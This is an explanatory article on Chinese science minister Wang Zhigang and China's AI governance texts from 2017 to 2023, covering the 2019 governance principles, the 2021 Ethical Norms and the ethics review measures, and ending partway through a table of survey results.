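# Wang Zhigang and China's AI Governance Principles and Ethics Norms

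## Wang's career and his first public remarks on AI, to March 2019

Wang Zhigang, born in Anhui province in 1957, was China's Minister of Science and Technology from March 2018 to October 2023. An expert committee that his ministry had set up wrote and published two of China's first national texts on responsible artificial intelligence: eight governance principles in June 2019 and a more detailed code of ethical norms in September 2021. Wang's own part in the public record is a series of interviews and press-conference answers that began in July 2017, before he was minister.

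### An engineer from the defence industry

BMBWF's *China* (2018), a briefing sheet from Austria's ministry for education and science, includes a CV of Wang. From 1976 to 1978 he worked in a commune near the city of Chuzhou as an "educated youth", one of millions of young people the state sent to the countryside. He then studied informatics at the Northwest Institute of Telecommunications Engineering, and in 1982 he joined the electronics ministry's 28th Research Institute, a military electronics institute. He stayed fourteen years and rose to deputy director general. In 1996 he took over a state software company, the China National Computer Software and Technology Service Corporation.

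From 1999 Wang helped set up China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state's defence electronics group. He became its deputy general manager in 2002 and ran it from September 2003 to March 2011. He holds a doctorate in management from Tsinghua University.

He moved from CETC to the ministry as a vice-minister. In July 2012 he became secretary of its Party leading group, which made him head of the ministry's Communist Party organisation while Wan Gang remained minister. He succeeded Wan in March 2018, after seven years at the ministry. Biographies sometimes confuse him with another Wang Zhigang, born in 1958, who was a manager at the oil company Sinopec.

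### What the ministry controls

The Ministry of Science and Technology exerts its influence mainly through funding. In its 2018 call for AI research proposals, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南*, it planned to spend about 870 million yuan of state funds on 16 research tasks. A project could run for three to five years and include up to ten institutions. Applicants for projects on technologies that many industries need had to at least match the state's money. The tasks fell under basic theory, shared key technologies, and sensors and chips. None of those headings concerns ethics or law, although the call's statement of aims mentions dealing properly with the new problems that AI may bring.

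The ministry had also set up national key laboratories and engineering research centres inside private firms, according to China Daily's *China to unleash the power of innovation* (2019), and had issued guidance with the national business federation on how such firms could take part in state research projects.

The science ministry's powers end where research becomes a product or a service. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content, and sector regulators license things like medical devices and vehicles. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handled industrial policy for AI, and issued a three-year action plan for the AI industry around the turn of 2018. *Translation* (2018), from DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, provides the plan in English. So a science minister who worries in public about face recognition can fund research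 on it, write rules of conduct for scientists and draft proposals for others to enact, but he cannot take a product off the market.

Vice-Minister Li Meng said at a briefing on 21 July 2017 that Wang's ministry, the state planning commission and the Chinese Academy of Engineering had drafted China's national AI strategy together (State Council Information Office, 2017). Li said the idea came from a group of senior engineers and scientists who had proposed a national AI research programme a year earlier.

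### The 2017 plan and Wang's first interview

That strategy is the New Generation AI Development Plan. The State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), to give it its Chinese title, carries the date 8 July 2017, and the government made it public on 20 July. Most of it concerns research and industry. It also sets a timetable for ethics and law, which readers can follow in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017):

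| Target year | What the plan asks for on ethics and law |
|---|---|
| 2020 | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas of AI |
| 2025 | A first system of AI laws, ethical norms and policies, and the capacity to assess and control AI safety |
| 2030 | A more complete system of laws, norms and policies |

Later sections of the plan call for legal research on civil and criminal liability, privacy, property rights and information security, and for a system that traces harm back to whoever is responsible for it. They also call for a code of conduct for people who design AI products. Safety rules were to come soonest for self-driving vehicles and service robots, because those applications were closest to use. The plan set work for government departments but was not itself law. It still meant that somebody had to produce ethical norms of some kind by 2020.

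Wang explained the plan to the state news agency Xinhua the day after its release. *构筑人工智能先发优势 把握新一轮科技革命战略主动* ("Building a first-mover advantage in AI"), by Chen, Yu and Hu, printed his answers at length. Asked about goals, he said China aimed to be level with the world's leaders by 2020, ahead in some technologies and applications by 2025, and one of the world's main centres of AI innovation by 2030. His answer left out the plan's ethics and law targets for the same years.

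When reporters raised the worries of well-known scientists and business leaders about jobs, ethics and security, Wang replied that AI, like any other new technology, was a "double-edged sword" (双刃剑). He said it could change the structure of employment, strike at law and social ethics, invade personal privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. A Chinese science journal included the passage in its column of notable quotations, *科技界声音* (2017) ("Voices of the science community"), though news reports in March 2019 treated the phrase as new.

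In response to these problems, he said the government would study the legal questions early and speed up safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots, as the plan had said. It would build a system of supervision, with product assessments and action against data abuse and invasions of privacy, and encourage companies to regulate themselves. Workers would get retraining and a better safety net.

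In these remarks Wang, one of the plan's sponsors, was repeating its programme, and his list of immediate steps is more telling. Chen and colleagues report that when asked what the ministry would do first, he named a major research project, local pilot areas, open-source platforms, and policy research together with publicity to create a good environment for AI. He did not list a text on ethics, though the pilot areas were to try out reforms in policy and regulation, among other things.

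In the same interview, Wang said that the technical and social sides of AI are hard to separate, so industrial policy and social policy have to be coordinated. He wanted to encourage AI development and regulate it at the same time, but he did not say what should happen when those aims conflict.

### A quiet 2018

Wan Gang was still science minister during the legislature's annual session in March 2018. Xinhua's *China to publish guideline on AI development* (2018) reported his promise there that China would soon publish a guideline and detailed regulations on AI development. Wang took office later that month, and searches for early statements by "the science minister" easily turn up Wan's words instead of Wang's. None of Wang's AI statements from the rest of the year drew nearly as much attention as the 2017 interview.

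Xi Jinping set the official line on AI risk in September 2018, in a letter to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He wrote that AI raised new issues in law, security, employment, ethics and governance, and called for deeper international cooperation on them. Xinhua's *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕* (2018) carries the text in Chinese and English. Wang therefore took little political risk when he said much the same six months later.

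### The gene-editing scandal

In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos. Trivium China's *Technology should be ethical* recounts the international scandal that followed and the three-year prison sentence he received about a year later. The case also exposed the lack of systematic criminal law on gene editing in China, which until then had governed it mostly through administrative rules and ethical guidelines, according to Li (2026) in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*.

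At the annual session of March 2019, the first since the scandal, Premier Li Keqiang's opening-day work report called for stronger research ethics. Northwest University's *研工参考* (2019), a bulletin that collected press reports for graduate students, describes this as the first such mention in nearly twenty years. The legislature had also described AI legislation as a priority at its press conference on 4 March (China Daily, *Highlights of news conference of NPC session*, 2019). Reporters therefore had good reason to ask the science minister about both subjects.

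### 8 March 2019: the ministers' corridor

Wang spoke to reporters on Friday 8 March 2019 in the "ministers' corridor", the short press interviews that ministers give in the Great Hall of the People during the session. His appearance there in March 2023, when he discussed ChatGPT, was his fifth since 2018, according to Science and Technology Daily's *直面基础研究难点、用梅西解释ChatGPT……科技部部长王志刚回应热点* (2023).

Wang told the reporters that scientists had studied AI for more than sixty years, but that people were now worried about its effect on privacy and other social matters. The technology had moved out of the laboratory and into everyday life, he said, according to *Expanded intl cooperation on AI research coming* (Zhang, 2019). It was now entangled with law, ethics and social morality, and was developing faster than law, ethics and public governance.

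In response, he proposed more research towards new laws and regulations, and more work with other countries on the ethical and social questions. He also offered to cooperate on the technology itself, including algorithms and chips. He did not suggest slowing down. In Zhang's account, China would continue developing AI because the technology was so closely tied to people's livelihoods.

The South China Morning Post reported the same interview with a different emphasis. *Chinese science minister warns scientists not to overstep ethical bounds* (Chen, 2019) discusses the gene-edited babies first and uses AI as its second example. Wang condemned research like He Jiankui's, said that the ministry had a "clear position" on ethics, and also condemned scientists who falsify results. The article also includes his admission that the law was struggling to keep up, so that is the best attested of his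 remarks that day.

### 11 March 2019: was the pace "too aggressive"?

The following Monday he gave a full press conference on "making China a country of innovators", with a vice-minister and three department heads beside him, as the captions in Xinhua's *Ministry of Science and Technology holds press conference* (2019) show. According to Science and Technology Daily's *优化创新生态，让科研人员一心向学* (2019), he took eleven questions and spent much of the time on why basic research received only about 5 per cent of China's research spending and how to free scientists from grant paperwork.

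The best-known English report of the event is a story by the state broadcaster CGTN, *Tech minister* (Xia, 2019). Its headline quotes the minister as calling the pace of AI development "too aggressive", but the text does not support this. Xia quotes Wang directly as saying that AI in China is ahead of moral and legal progress, then adds, in the reporter's own words, that the pace might be too aggressive. The story also directly quotes Wang's phrase "double-edged sword", which he applies to technology in general. He says technology can bring benefit and risk, so turning it into applications has uncertain consequences.

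In the Chinese press report that Northwest University reprinted, Wang answers a question on research ethics and academic conduct. He says that AI and gene editing extend people's tools and abilities, but asks whether biometric identification might create a privacy problem. He asks scientists for a strong sense of responsibility and promises further documents or regulations on how they should behave and what rules apply when they turn results into products. He wants more people in science who are rational and have a sense of awe, and fewer who ignore the law for fame or profit. The Xuancheng Science and Technology Bureau's *激发创新创造活力* (2019), a repost of a second Chinese report, contains the same promise of rules and the same complaint about fame and profit.

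Neither account contains anything like "too aggressive". Both are condensed, so he may have said something close to it, but without a verbatim transcript the phrase can be attributed only to CGTN. It also fits badly with his remarks three days earlier, when he described law and ethics as slow and called for speeding them up.

### Privacy, slow law and the gaps in his account

In March 2019 Wang said that AI threatened privacy, giving biometric identification as his only concrete example, and that the law was falling behind the technology. Both concerns were reasonable. The remedy he gave on 11 March was shaped by the gene-editing affair, in which one scientist had broken the rules, and it is doubtful how far it applies to AI. Face recognition systems that invade people's privacy are usually deployed on purpose by a company or public body, so a more conscientious researcher would not change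 much. Wang may have focused on researchers because, as a minister, he had some authority over them.

Bai Chunli, president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, went further in the same week, though he was speaking about biotechnology. In remarks that Northwest University also reprinted, he argued that ethics and self-restraint would not stop people who set out to evade supervision, that rules from individual ministries were not enough, and that the legislature or the State Council had to act. He also asked how to make an ethics committee's opinion compulsory. That question applies equally to AI, but Wang did not address it.

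The reports of both days also do not mention jobs, which he had put first among the risks in 2017, or military AI, which he had mentioned that year only as a way to strengthen national defence. He raised biometrics without saying whether he was concerned about its use by the state or by companies, and he did not mention the possibility that people might lose control of advanced systems. He gave no date for any new AI rule and no penalty for breaking one. He also did not say who would write the rules, although his ministry had set up an expert committee on AI governance the month before.

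## The eight governance principles of June 2019

On 17 June 2019, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence published eight principles under the subtitle "Develop Responsible Artificial Intelligence". The Chinese text fills about two pages. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes the principles in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021) as the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics up to that time.

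### Who wrote them

The committee formally belonged to more than one ministry. According to the announcement of the principles, the office that coordinates the 2017 plan founded the committee, and CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* describes that office as a body of 15 ministries and commissions. Most press reports credit the science ministry. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019) dates the committee's creation to February 2019, while other reports give March.

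DigiChina lists seven members. The chair was Xue Lan, dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University, who had also sat since 2017 on an AI advisory committee that Wang announced. The other academics were Li Renhan of Shanghai University, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist in Shanghai. The remaining two members were Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi of Megvii, which makes face recognition systems.

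According to the announcement, the committee collected suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and asked various parties for their opinions. The announcement doesn't give the number of replies or describe what they changed. DigiChina adds that the investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations for the first meeting.

Wang publicised this work, but there is no evidence that he helped draft it. He spoke about it on 16 May 2019 at the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin, and three reports of the speech differ on who was doing the drafting. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2019) reports that the committee was drafting a governance code. Lin's *China mulls regulations on Artificial Intelligence governance* says Wang's ministry was working on the code and would release it for public consultation. *President stresses AI's role in growth* (Yang, Fan and Ouyang, 2019) says "China"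 was drafting "regulations and standards", which suggests something binding. The document published a month later was not a regulation, and only the committee signed it.

### What each principle asks

The preamble addresses "all parties" connected with AI development. The principles themselves are less clear about who should do what:

| Principle | What it asks | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harmony and friendliness to humans | AI that serves common well-being, fits human values and protects society; no misuse or abuse | Anyone involved in AI development |
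| 2. Fairness and justice | Equal opportunity; no bias or discrimination in data, algorithms, products or their use | Whoever gathers data, designs algorithms, or builds and applies products |
| 3. Inclusion and sharing | Greener AI, modernised industries, smaller regional gaps, AI education, help for disadvantaged groups, no data or platform monopolies | Nobody named; much of it is work for government |
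| 4. Respect for privacy | A right to know and to choose; limits on handling personal data; a way to withdraw consent | Those who handle personal data |
| 5. Safety and controllability | Transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable systems; the capacity to assess their safety | Builders of AI systems, by implication |
| 6. Shared responsibility | Respect for law, ethics and standards; an accountability mechanism; notice of risks; no illegal use | Developers, users and other parties, by name |
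| 7. Open cooperation | Work across disciplines and borders towards an international framework that respects each country's practices | International bodies, government, research institutes, schools, companies, social organisations and the public, by name |
| 8. Agile governance | Early discovery and handling of risks while AI develops; attention to a product's whole life; research on more advanced AI | Regulators and researchers, by implication |

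Much of the last column is inference, because the subject of most sentences in the Chinese text is "AI" or "AI development". A company reading the third principle, for example, cannot tell whether it or the state is responsible for narrowing regional gaps.

Another problem with the second principle is that it calls for an end to bias without choosing a definition of fairness. Huang, the committee member from Peking University, surveyed the technical side with two colleagues and found no consensus on which definition to use (Wu, Huang and Gong, *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, 2020). One definition requires an algorithm to decide in favour of different groups at equal rates, while another requires it to treat similar individuals alike. Some definitions are incompatible with each other.

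### Auditing, tracing and responsibility

Under the fifth principle, AI systems should "gradually" become auditable, open to supervision, traceable and trustworthy. If a bank's system refuses someone a loan, an auditor tracing the refusal needs to know which data trained the model, which version was running and how it reached the decision. Wu and colleagues call such records "provenance" and expect government auditors to rely on them after accidents and in legal cases. The other tools they list are testing, which checks a system's outputs against its inputs; verification, which tries to prove mathematically how the system will behave; and interpretation, which tries to explain its inner workings.

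In 2019, few researchers had studied provenance for AI, and no verification method could cope with modern deep learning systems, so "gradually" was a fair description of the technology. But the principle sets no date and does not say which records to keep, so a company could keep none and still claim to be making progress. The English text that China Daily published under the committee's name, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), is weaker still, calling only for systems to become "easier to audit and monitor".

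The sixth principle calls for an accountability mechanism that makes clear the responsibilities of developers, users and 受用者 (*shouyongzhe*), roughly the people on the receiving end. DigiChina translates the word as "beneficiaries", and the committee's English version has "relevant parties". Neither fits someone whose loan application an algorithm has rejected, since that person is not the system's user and has hardly benefited from it. Giving such people responsibilities is strange too, although the principle also requires that people be told of possible risks and effects.

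The principle does not specify how to divide the blame. If a hospital follows a faulty diagnosis from a system it bought, the principle makes both the hospital and the seller responsible in some sense, but does not specify which of them should compensate the patient.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both safety, meaning protection from accidents and malfunctions, and security, meaning protection from attackers or threats to the state. DigiChina translates it as "safety/security", where the committee's English version usually has "safety". Chinese policy texts apply the word even more broadly. Guidelines on AI *anquan* from August 2019, whose translators rendered the word as "security", cover software bugs, hackers, algorithmic bias and unemployment (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, *WAIC Artificial Intelligence Security and Rule of Law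 Guidelines (2019)*).

The fifth principle uses *anquan* in a technical context, in the same sentence as robustness and resistance to interference. An engineer could reasonably read it as a request for cars that brake properly and cannot be hacked. The first principle makes 社会安全, the *anquan* of society, a precondition for AI development. The committee's English version translates this as "social security", which to most English readers means pensions. MERICS takes it to mean stability, with collective well-being, as the Communist Party defines it, placed above individual freedom. On that reading, which the word "safety" alone would not suggest, a surveillance system that helps the police keep order could satisfy the principle.

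The term "human rights" in the same sentence presents a similar difficulty. Both English versions use it, but the Chinese is 人类权益, the rights and interests of humans, rather than 人权, the standard term for human rights. MERICS warned that the reference to human rights does not imply support for liberal democratic values. The absence of the standard term from the Chinese text is a stronger reason for caution.

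### Research on more advanced AI

The eighth principle ends by calling for continued research on the potential risks of more advanced AI, so that AI always develops in ways that benefit humanity. Zeng Yi drew attention to this long-term work at the launch, according to China Economic Review's *China issues AI governance principles*. He had also been lead drafter of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), which came out three weeks earlier. That document calls for research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and superintelligence (AI with abilities beyond a person's). The national text uses neither term. It also names no institution to do the research and does not specify what should happen if the findings are alarming.

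According to one common account of Chinese policy, in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021), China's approach to AI ethics starts from what AI is doing now, not from what it might become. That account fits most of the eight principles well, but not this one.

Some of the people involved have continued to speak on the subject. Li Meng, a vice-minister under Wang, told a Beijing forum in March 2026 that humanity must prevent AI from acquiring abilities beyond human control, and that this would require international cooperation and agile governance (China Development Forum record, 2026). The following month, Xue Lan joined American and Chinese scholars in Washington to warn of existential risks from AI, as his institute reported in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026).

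### The principles of April and May 2019

Several other groups published AI principles or guidelines shortly before the committee did. In April 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published guidelines with seven requirements. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles on 22 May. The Beijing principles followed on 25 May. They had the backing of two universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). On 31 May China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released a draft pledge for companies and research bodies.

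All these texts overlap heavily. Wu and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 20 sets of AI principles from around the world. The recurring themes were privacy and security, safety and reliability, transparency, accountability and fairness, and all of them appear in the committee's text. MERICS thought some of the committee's key points closely resembled the European guidelines, a sign that Chinese researchers were reading them.

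The omissions from the national principles are more revealing. The principles include "controllability" but do not state that a human should be able to step in. The European guidelines have a separate requirement for human agency and oversight. The Chinese industry pledge, a voluntary draft from two weeks earlier that DigiChina translated, says that people must be able to take over a system promptly before it gets out of control. The pledge also mentions human freedom and dignity, and lists race, gender, nationality, age and religious belief as grounds on which algorithms must not discriminate. The national principles name no grounds. Because the pledge also came from China, politics outside the country cannot explain why the national principles were less specific on discrimination.

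The OECD principles tie AI to human rights, democratic values and the rule of law. China did not adopt them, but it accepted the G20's non-binding version, which drew on the OECD text. Under the committee's seventh principle, by contrast, any international framework should fully respect each country's own principles and practices.

The Chinese text also covers modernising industries, reducing regional disparities and agile governance, which have no close match in the European guidelines. Fung and Etienne see a deeper contrast between the European text, which tells developers what they "must" do to prevent harm to individuals, and the Chinese one, which describes an ideal for society to work towards. Part of their evidence is weak, because they quote the Chinese principles as asking developers to eliminate bias "as much as possible", a qualification found only in the English version. Their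 other example, that transparency should improve "continuously", is in the Chinese original. The European guidelines were also voluntary, even though they said "must".

### Was China first?

On 5 March 2023, Wang spoke again about the eight principles in the ministers' corridor. That day Zhang (2023), in *Minister calls for ethical AI development*, reported that he said China was the first country to propose "an eight-item principle on AI governance". The next day's version, *Minister calls on scientists for responsible use of AI* (2023), reports only that China proposed one in 2019.

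The word "first" probably came from Wang, not the reporter. Science and Technology Daily reports that he said China 首先提出 the eight principles, which most naturally means "was the first to propose". China Daily's bilingual page (2023) prints the same Chinese phrase beside an English sentence without "first". State television's translated excerpts of the interview, in CCTV+'s *China-Minister Interviews/Artificial Intelligence* (2023), omit the passage, so his exact words remain uncertain.

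Wang was wrong if he meant that China was the first to produce national or international principles for AI. The European guidelines were more than two months older, and dozens of governments had signed up to the OECD's. At the Tianjin congress where Wang announced the drafting, the Japanese politician Ryu Shionoya spoke about social principles for AI. Four days before the launch, TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction but still not enough* (2019) described the Beijing text as the latest in "a long list" of such statements. Wang was right if he meant only that no other country had proposed these particular eight principles, but any country could say the same of its own document.

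The clearest evidence against Wang's claim comes from Zeng Yi, a member of the committee. Zhang's *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (2019) quotes him as saying at the launch that some 40 nations and international organisations had already published guidelines. He thought it crucial for China to "be a part of the conversation", a more modest and more accurate claim than Wang's.

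### Broad aims and no enforcement

The principles are soft law, with no penalties, no deadlines and no body to hear complaints. AGORA, a database of AI policies, classes them as "aspirational" in its entry *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Many countries had published similar texts. MERICS accepts that the gap between principle and practice is not unique to China, but considers it especially wide there because the Party relies on AI for political control.

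Its main argument concerns incentives. The state is often a major customer of the companies that promise to behave ethically, buying face recognition and other surveillance tools from them. Megvii, the obvious case, had a seat on the governance committee and its own AI ethics principles, yet MERICS names it among the companies linked to software for tracking ethnic minorities. It also had an ethics committee, but one of the listed members said he had never joined. Such a company has little reason to apply the first two principles to police contracts, and nothing in the text forces it to.

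Experts at the launch called the principles a framework for scientists and lawmakers, Zhang reported, and Li Renhan wanted AI specialists to work with legislators on timely rules that would still "leave room for exploration and growth". A year later Xue Lan said that more AI companies had written internal policies based on the principles, and that companies should collect less user data and protect it better, alongside government legislation (Dou, *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*, 2020). Xue was judging the work of a committee he chaired, and Dou's report doesn't name any of the companies.

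The reply is convincing for later documents of the same kind. The Ethical Norms of 2021 state that they refine and implement the principles. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal of October 2023, repeats almost exactly the first principle's wording on common well-being, society's *anquan* and people's rights and interests.

It is less convincing for binding law, where public anger seems to have mattered more. MERICS traces early rules on deepfakes (AI-made or altered images, video and audio) to the outcry over the face-swapping app ZAO in August 2019. Lawsuits over face recognition, starting with one against a Hangzhou wildlife park, preceded tighter rules on biometric data. The promise of later law also doesn't settle the conflict over incentives. The data protection rules China was developing restricted companies but left the government almost free to use personal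 data for policing, so even a strictly enforced privacy principle might have done little about the surveillance that most worried critics.

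## The 2021 ethical norms and the ethics review rules that followed

On 25 September 2021 the governance committee published the Ethical Norms (*新一代人工智能伦理规范*, 2021), a code of conduct to put its 2019 principles into practice. The code has 25 articles and took effect the same day. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published part of it in English in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021).

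Like the principles, the code is soft law. Binding duties came from a separate system of ethics review, which Party and government bodies built for all of science between 2019 and 2023 and adapted to AI in 2026.

### Six requirements and four groups

Article 3 sets six basic requirements for everyone who works with AI: improve human well-being, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, take responsibility, and learn about AI ethics. The last requirement includes advice not to underestimate or exaggerate ethical risks.

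The eighteen specific requirements divide people and organisations by what they do:

| Group | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Managers (Articles 5–9) | Those who make AI strategy, policy and standards, allocate resources or supervise | Stay within their powers, monitor risks, set an example, avoid chasing quick results |
| Developers (Articles 10–13) | Those who do research or develop technology and products | Review their own work, improve data quality, make systems more transparent, avoid bias |
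| Suppliers (Articles 14–17) | Those who produce, operate or sell AI products and services | Form no data or platform monopolies, sell nothing substandard, tell users about the AI and its limits, plan for emergencies and compensation |
| Users (Articles 18–22) | Those who buy, consume or operate AI products and services | Assess a product before use, avoid misuse, do nothing illegal with it, report flaws, learn to run it safely |

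This division is the clearest improvement on the 2019 text, which mostly left open who should do what. The 2021 norms also cover the state, and Article 7 forbids officials who manage AI from infringing people's lawful rights by misusing their power. Because the definition of use includes procurement, a police bureau that buys face recognition counts as a user and should consider the lawful interests of the people it films. But Article 20 strictly forbids endangering national and public security, which leaves room for police surveillance, much as the 2019 principles did.

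The 2021 norms also make smaller changes. Article 3 calls for respect for human rights, using the standard Chinese term that the 2019 principles had avoided. The norms drop the 2019 call for research on the risks of more advanced AI, and Article 8 contains only a general call for managers to study the potential risks of AI development.

### The rights to leave and to halt

The fourth basic requirement contains a passage on human control that the 2019 principles lacked. In close translation, people must have full power to make their own decisions. They have the right to choose whether to accept services that AI provides, to leave an interaction with AI at any time, and to halt an AI system at any time. AI must always remain under human control.

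CSET translates the third right as a right to "terminate" a system. The Chinese verb, 中止, is closer to "suspend", while its homophone 终止 means to end something permanently.

The code gives all these rights to 人类 (humankind), which makes the right to halt hard to apply. A bank can't let every customer switch off its systems, so the right presumably belongs to someone in particular, but the code doesn't specify whom. The right to leave is more practical, because Article 16 requires suppliers to give users a simple way to choose or leave an AI mode. The nearest equivalent for halting a system is Article 17, which requires suppliers to be ready to help "relevant parties" intervene in accordance with the law.

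### A loan model under the Ethical Norms

Suppose a software company trains a model to score loan applicants, a second company sells it as a service, and a bank buys it.

Article 11 requires the developer to obey data laws and improve the accuracy and completeness of its data. Under Article 13, it should strengthen ethics review while collecting data and building the algorithm, and avoid bias in both. If the bank's loan officers used to turn down people from poor districts, a model trained on their decisions will probably do the same, and this is the stage to catch it. Under Article 12, the developer should make the model explainable and "gradually" make it auditable, the same loose wording as in 2019.

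The supplier may not sell a model that fails quality standards (Article 15). It must disclose that the service uses AI and label the service's functions and limits, such as poor performance on self-employed applicants (Article 16). It must also monitor the system, respond to user complaints and prepare a plan for compensating losses (Article 17).

The bank, as user, should assess the model before relying on it (Article 18) and understand what it is suitable for (Article 19). If staff notice that the model rejects nearly everyone from one district, Article 21 requires the bank to tell the relevant parties and help fix the problem.

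The applicant's position is less clear. The bank also operates a service that uses AI. If she counts as a user of that service, the bank would be her supplier and would have to tell her about the model under Article 16. If she doesn't, she has only weaker protection, such as the bank's duty under Article 19 to respect people's right not to use AI. No article expressly entitles her to the reasons for a refusal.

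If the developer skipped the review and its model discriminated, the Ethical Norms would impose no penalty. Article 23 has the governance committee interpret the code and guide its implementation, but gives it no power to investigate or fine. CSET notes that the text specifies no means of enforcement and no punishment. Any penalty would have to come from another law, for instance if the developer had collected personal data illegally. Several articles use the words "forbid" and "strictly forbid", but the code sets no penalty for violating those articles either.

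### From a national committee to Party policy, 2019–2022

The wider system began on 24 July 2019, when a Party committee on reform approved a plan for a national science and technology ethics committee, according to China Daily's *国家科技伦理委员会* (2019). This was eight months after the gene-editing scandal broke. Wang's personal part in the decision is unclear, but his ministry's is better documented because it later ran the new committee's secretariat.

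On 28 July 2021, the ministry's department for supervision and research integrity published draft opinions on science ethics for comment. The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the final version, *关于加强科技伦理治理的意见* (2022), on 20 March 2022, giving it far more authority than a ministry paper. AGORA has an English text, *Opinion on Strengthening Science and Technology Ethics Governance* (2022). The opinion sets five principles for all research: human well-being, respect for life, fairness, reasonable control of risk, and openness. It also includes a commitment to study ethics legislation for AI, medicine and the life sciences before the end of 2025.

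CSET's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), a translation of the draft, describes the final version as closely resembling it. The differences are still worth noting, because several of them weaken the text:

- The draft required an ethics committee at any institution working in fields such as AI, or doing ethically sensitive research. The final text requires one only where both conditions hold.
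- The draft would have explored public registration of ethics committees and high-risk projects, partly so that society could supervise them. The final text keeps registration but drops that purpose.
- The draft allowed permanent bans from research for serious offenders. The final text bars people from state-funded work only for a limited period, although they can also lose their professional qualifications.

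The final opinions added a second review by outside experts for high-risk work. They also advise the news media not to apply the idea of science ethics too broadly, which is somewhat at odds with their call for more public discussion.

Wang's own words on science ethics from mid-2019 to 2022 are much harder to find than his ministry's documents, though he may still have spoken about it. CSET's *2022 Nationwide S&T Work Conference Convened in Beijing* (2022) describes a national conference the ministry held that January to review the past year and set new priorities, where a minister could easily have raised the subject. But the opinions and the Ethical Norms are collective texts, and it would be a mistake to treat their wording as Wang's personal view.

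### The review measures of September 2023

In trial measures dated 7 September 2023, the ministry and nine other bodies set out the procedure that the opinions needed. A science committee of the Central Military Commission was among the ten, and the Party's new Central Science and Technology Commission approved the text, according to the ministry's notice of issue (2023). The ministry made the measures public on 8 October, in Wang's last month as minister, and they took effect on 1 December. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) is a full translation.

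Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies must set up an ethics committee if they work in fields such as AI and their research involves "sensitive" areas of ethics. The measures don't define "sensitive", so an AI company has some freedom to decide that the duty doesn't apply to it. A committee needs at least seven members, including experts in ethics and law and people from outside the organisation. An organisation without a suitable committee must commission another organisation's committee to review its work.

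A project leader whose work the measures cover submits the research plan, a risk assessment and an emergency plan to an ethics review committee. At least five committee members must attend the review meeting, and two-thirds of those present must approve the project. For work with data and algorithms, the committee checks compliance with data law, the fairness, transparency and controllability of the system, and the protection of users. It normally decides within 30 days, reviews the project again at least once a year, and can suspend or end it.

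Seven kinds of research need a second review by outside experts. Three of them concern AI:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

The local authority or the responsible ministry appoints a panel of at least five experts, two-thirds of whom must agree to an approval. The organisation's own committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion, and checks the project at least every six months. No second review is needed where another regulator already approves such work and makes ethics a condition of approval.

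The loan model would need a first review because developing it uses personal data, but not a second, since lending isn't a matter of safety or health. The list seems to reflect what the state considers dangerous, namely physical harm and uncontrolled public opinion, more than the everyday discrimination that an article of the Ethical Norms covers.

Skipping the review now has consequences, at least on paper. The measures list violations such as working without approval, going beyond what the committee approved and obtaining approval by fraud. They contain no fines, so "the agency with jurisdiction" must penalise offenders under other laws, and civil or criminal liability may follow. The organisation investigates first, unless it or its managers are the suspects, in which case a higher authority investigates. For state-funded projects, the body managing the project organises the investigation.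 The 2022 opinions had already listed sanctions such as stopping the work, recovering grants and withdrawing awards, but losing a grant has little effect on a company that pays for its own research.

In 2019, Bai Chunli raised the question of how to make an ethics committee's opinion binding. The measures partly do this by barring researchers from going ahead without approval. But the researcher's employer, which has an interest in the project's success, appoints and funds most committees.

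Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin (2024) raise further doubts in their largely favourable analysis, *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*. They write that many ethics committees merely stamped grant applications under deadline pressure, and that ethics review was "almost blank" at most companies working on AI, big data or synthetic biology. They consider it unrealistic to rely on researchers to report that their own work belongs on the high-risk list, and they expect panels in different places to apply different standards.

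### What 313 organisations reported

The best figures on how review works come from a survey reported in Xia Ting, Wang Liqi and Ge Haitao's *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (2026). It ran from May to July 2024, about half a year after the measures took effect, and went to organisations that had held national research grants in biomedicine and health since 2016. The person in charge of ethics at each organisation answered questions on rules, committees, training, risk monitoring and cooperation with outside groups. Of the 386 replies, 313 were usable.

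| | Universities (99) | Research institutes (72) | Medical institutions (53) | Companies (89) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had some internal ethics rules | 94.9% | 86.1% | 100% | 52.8% |
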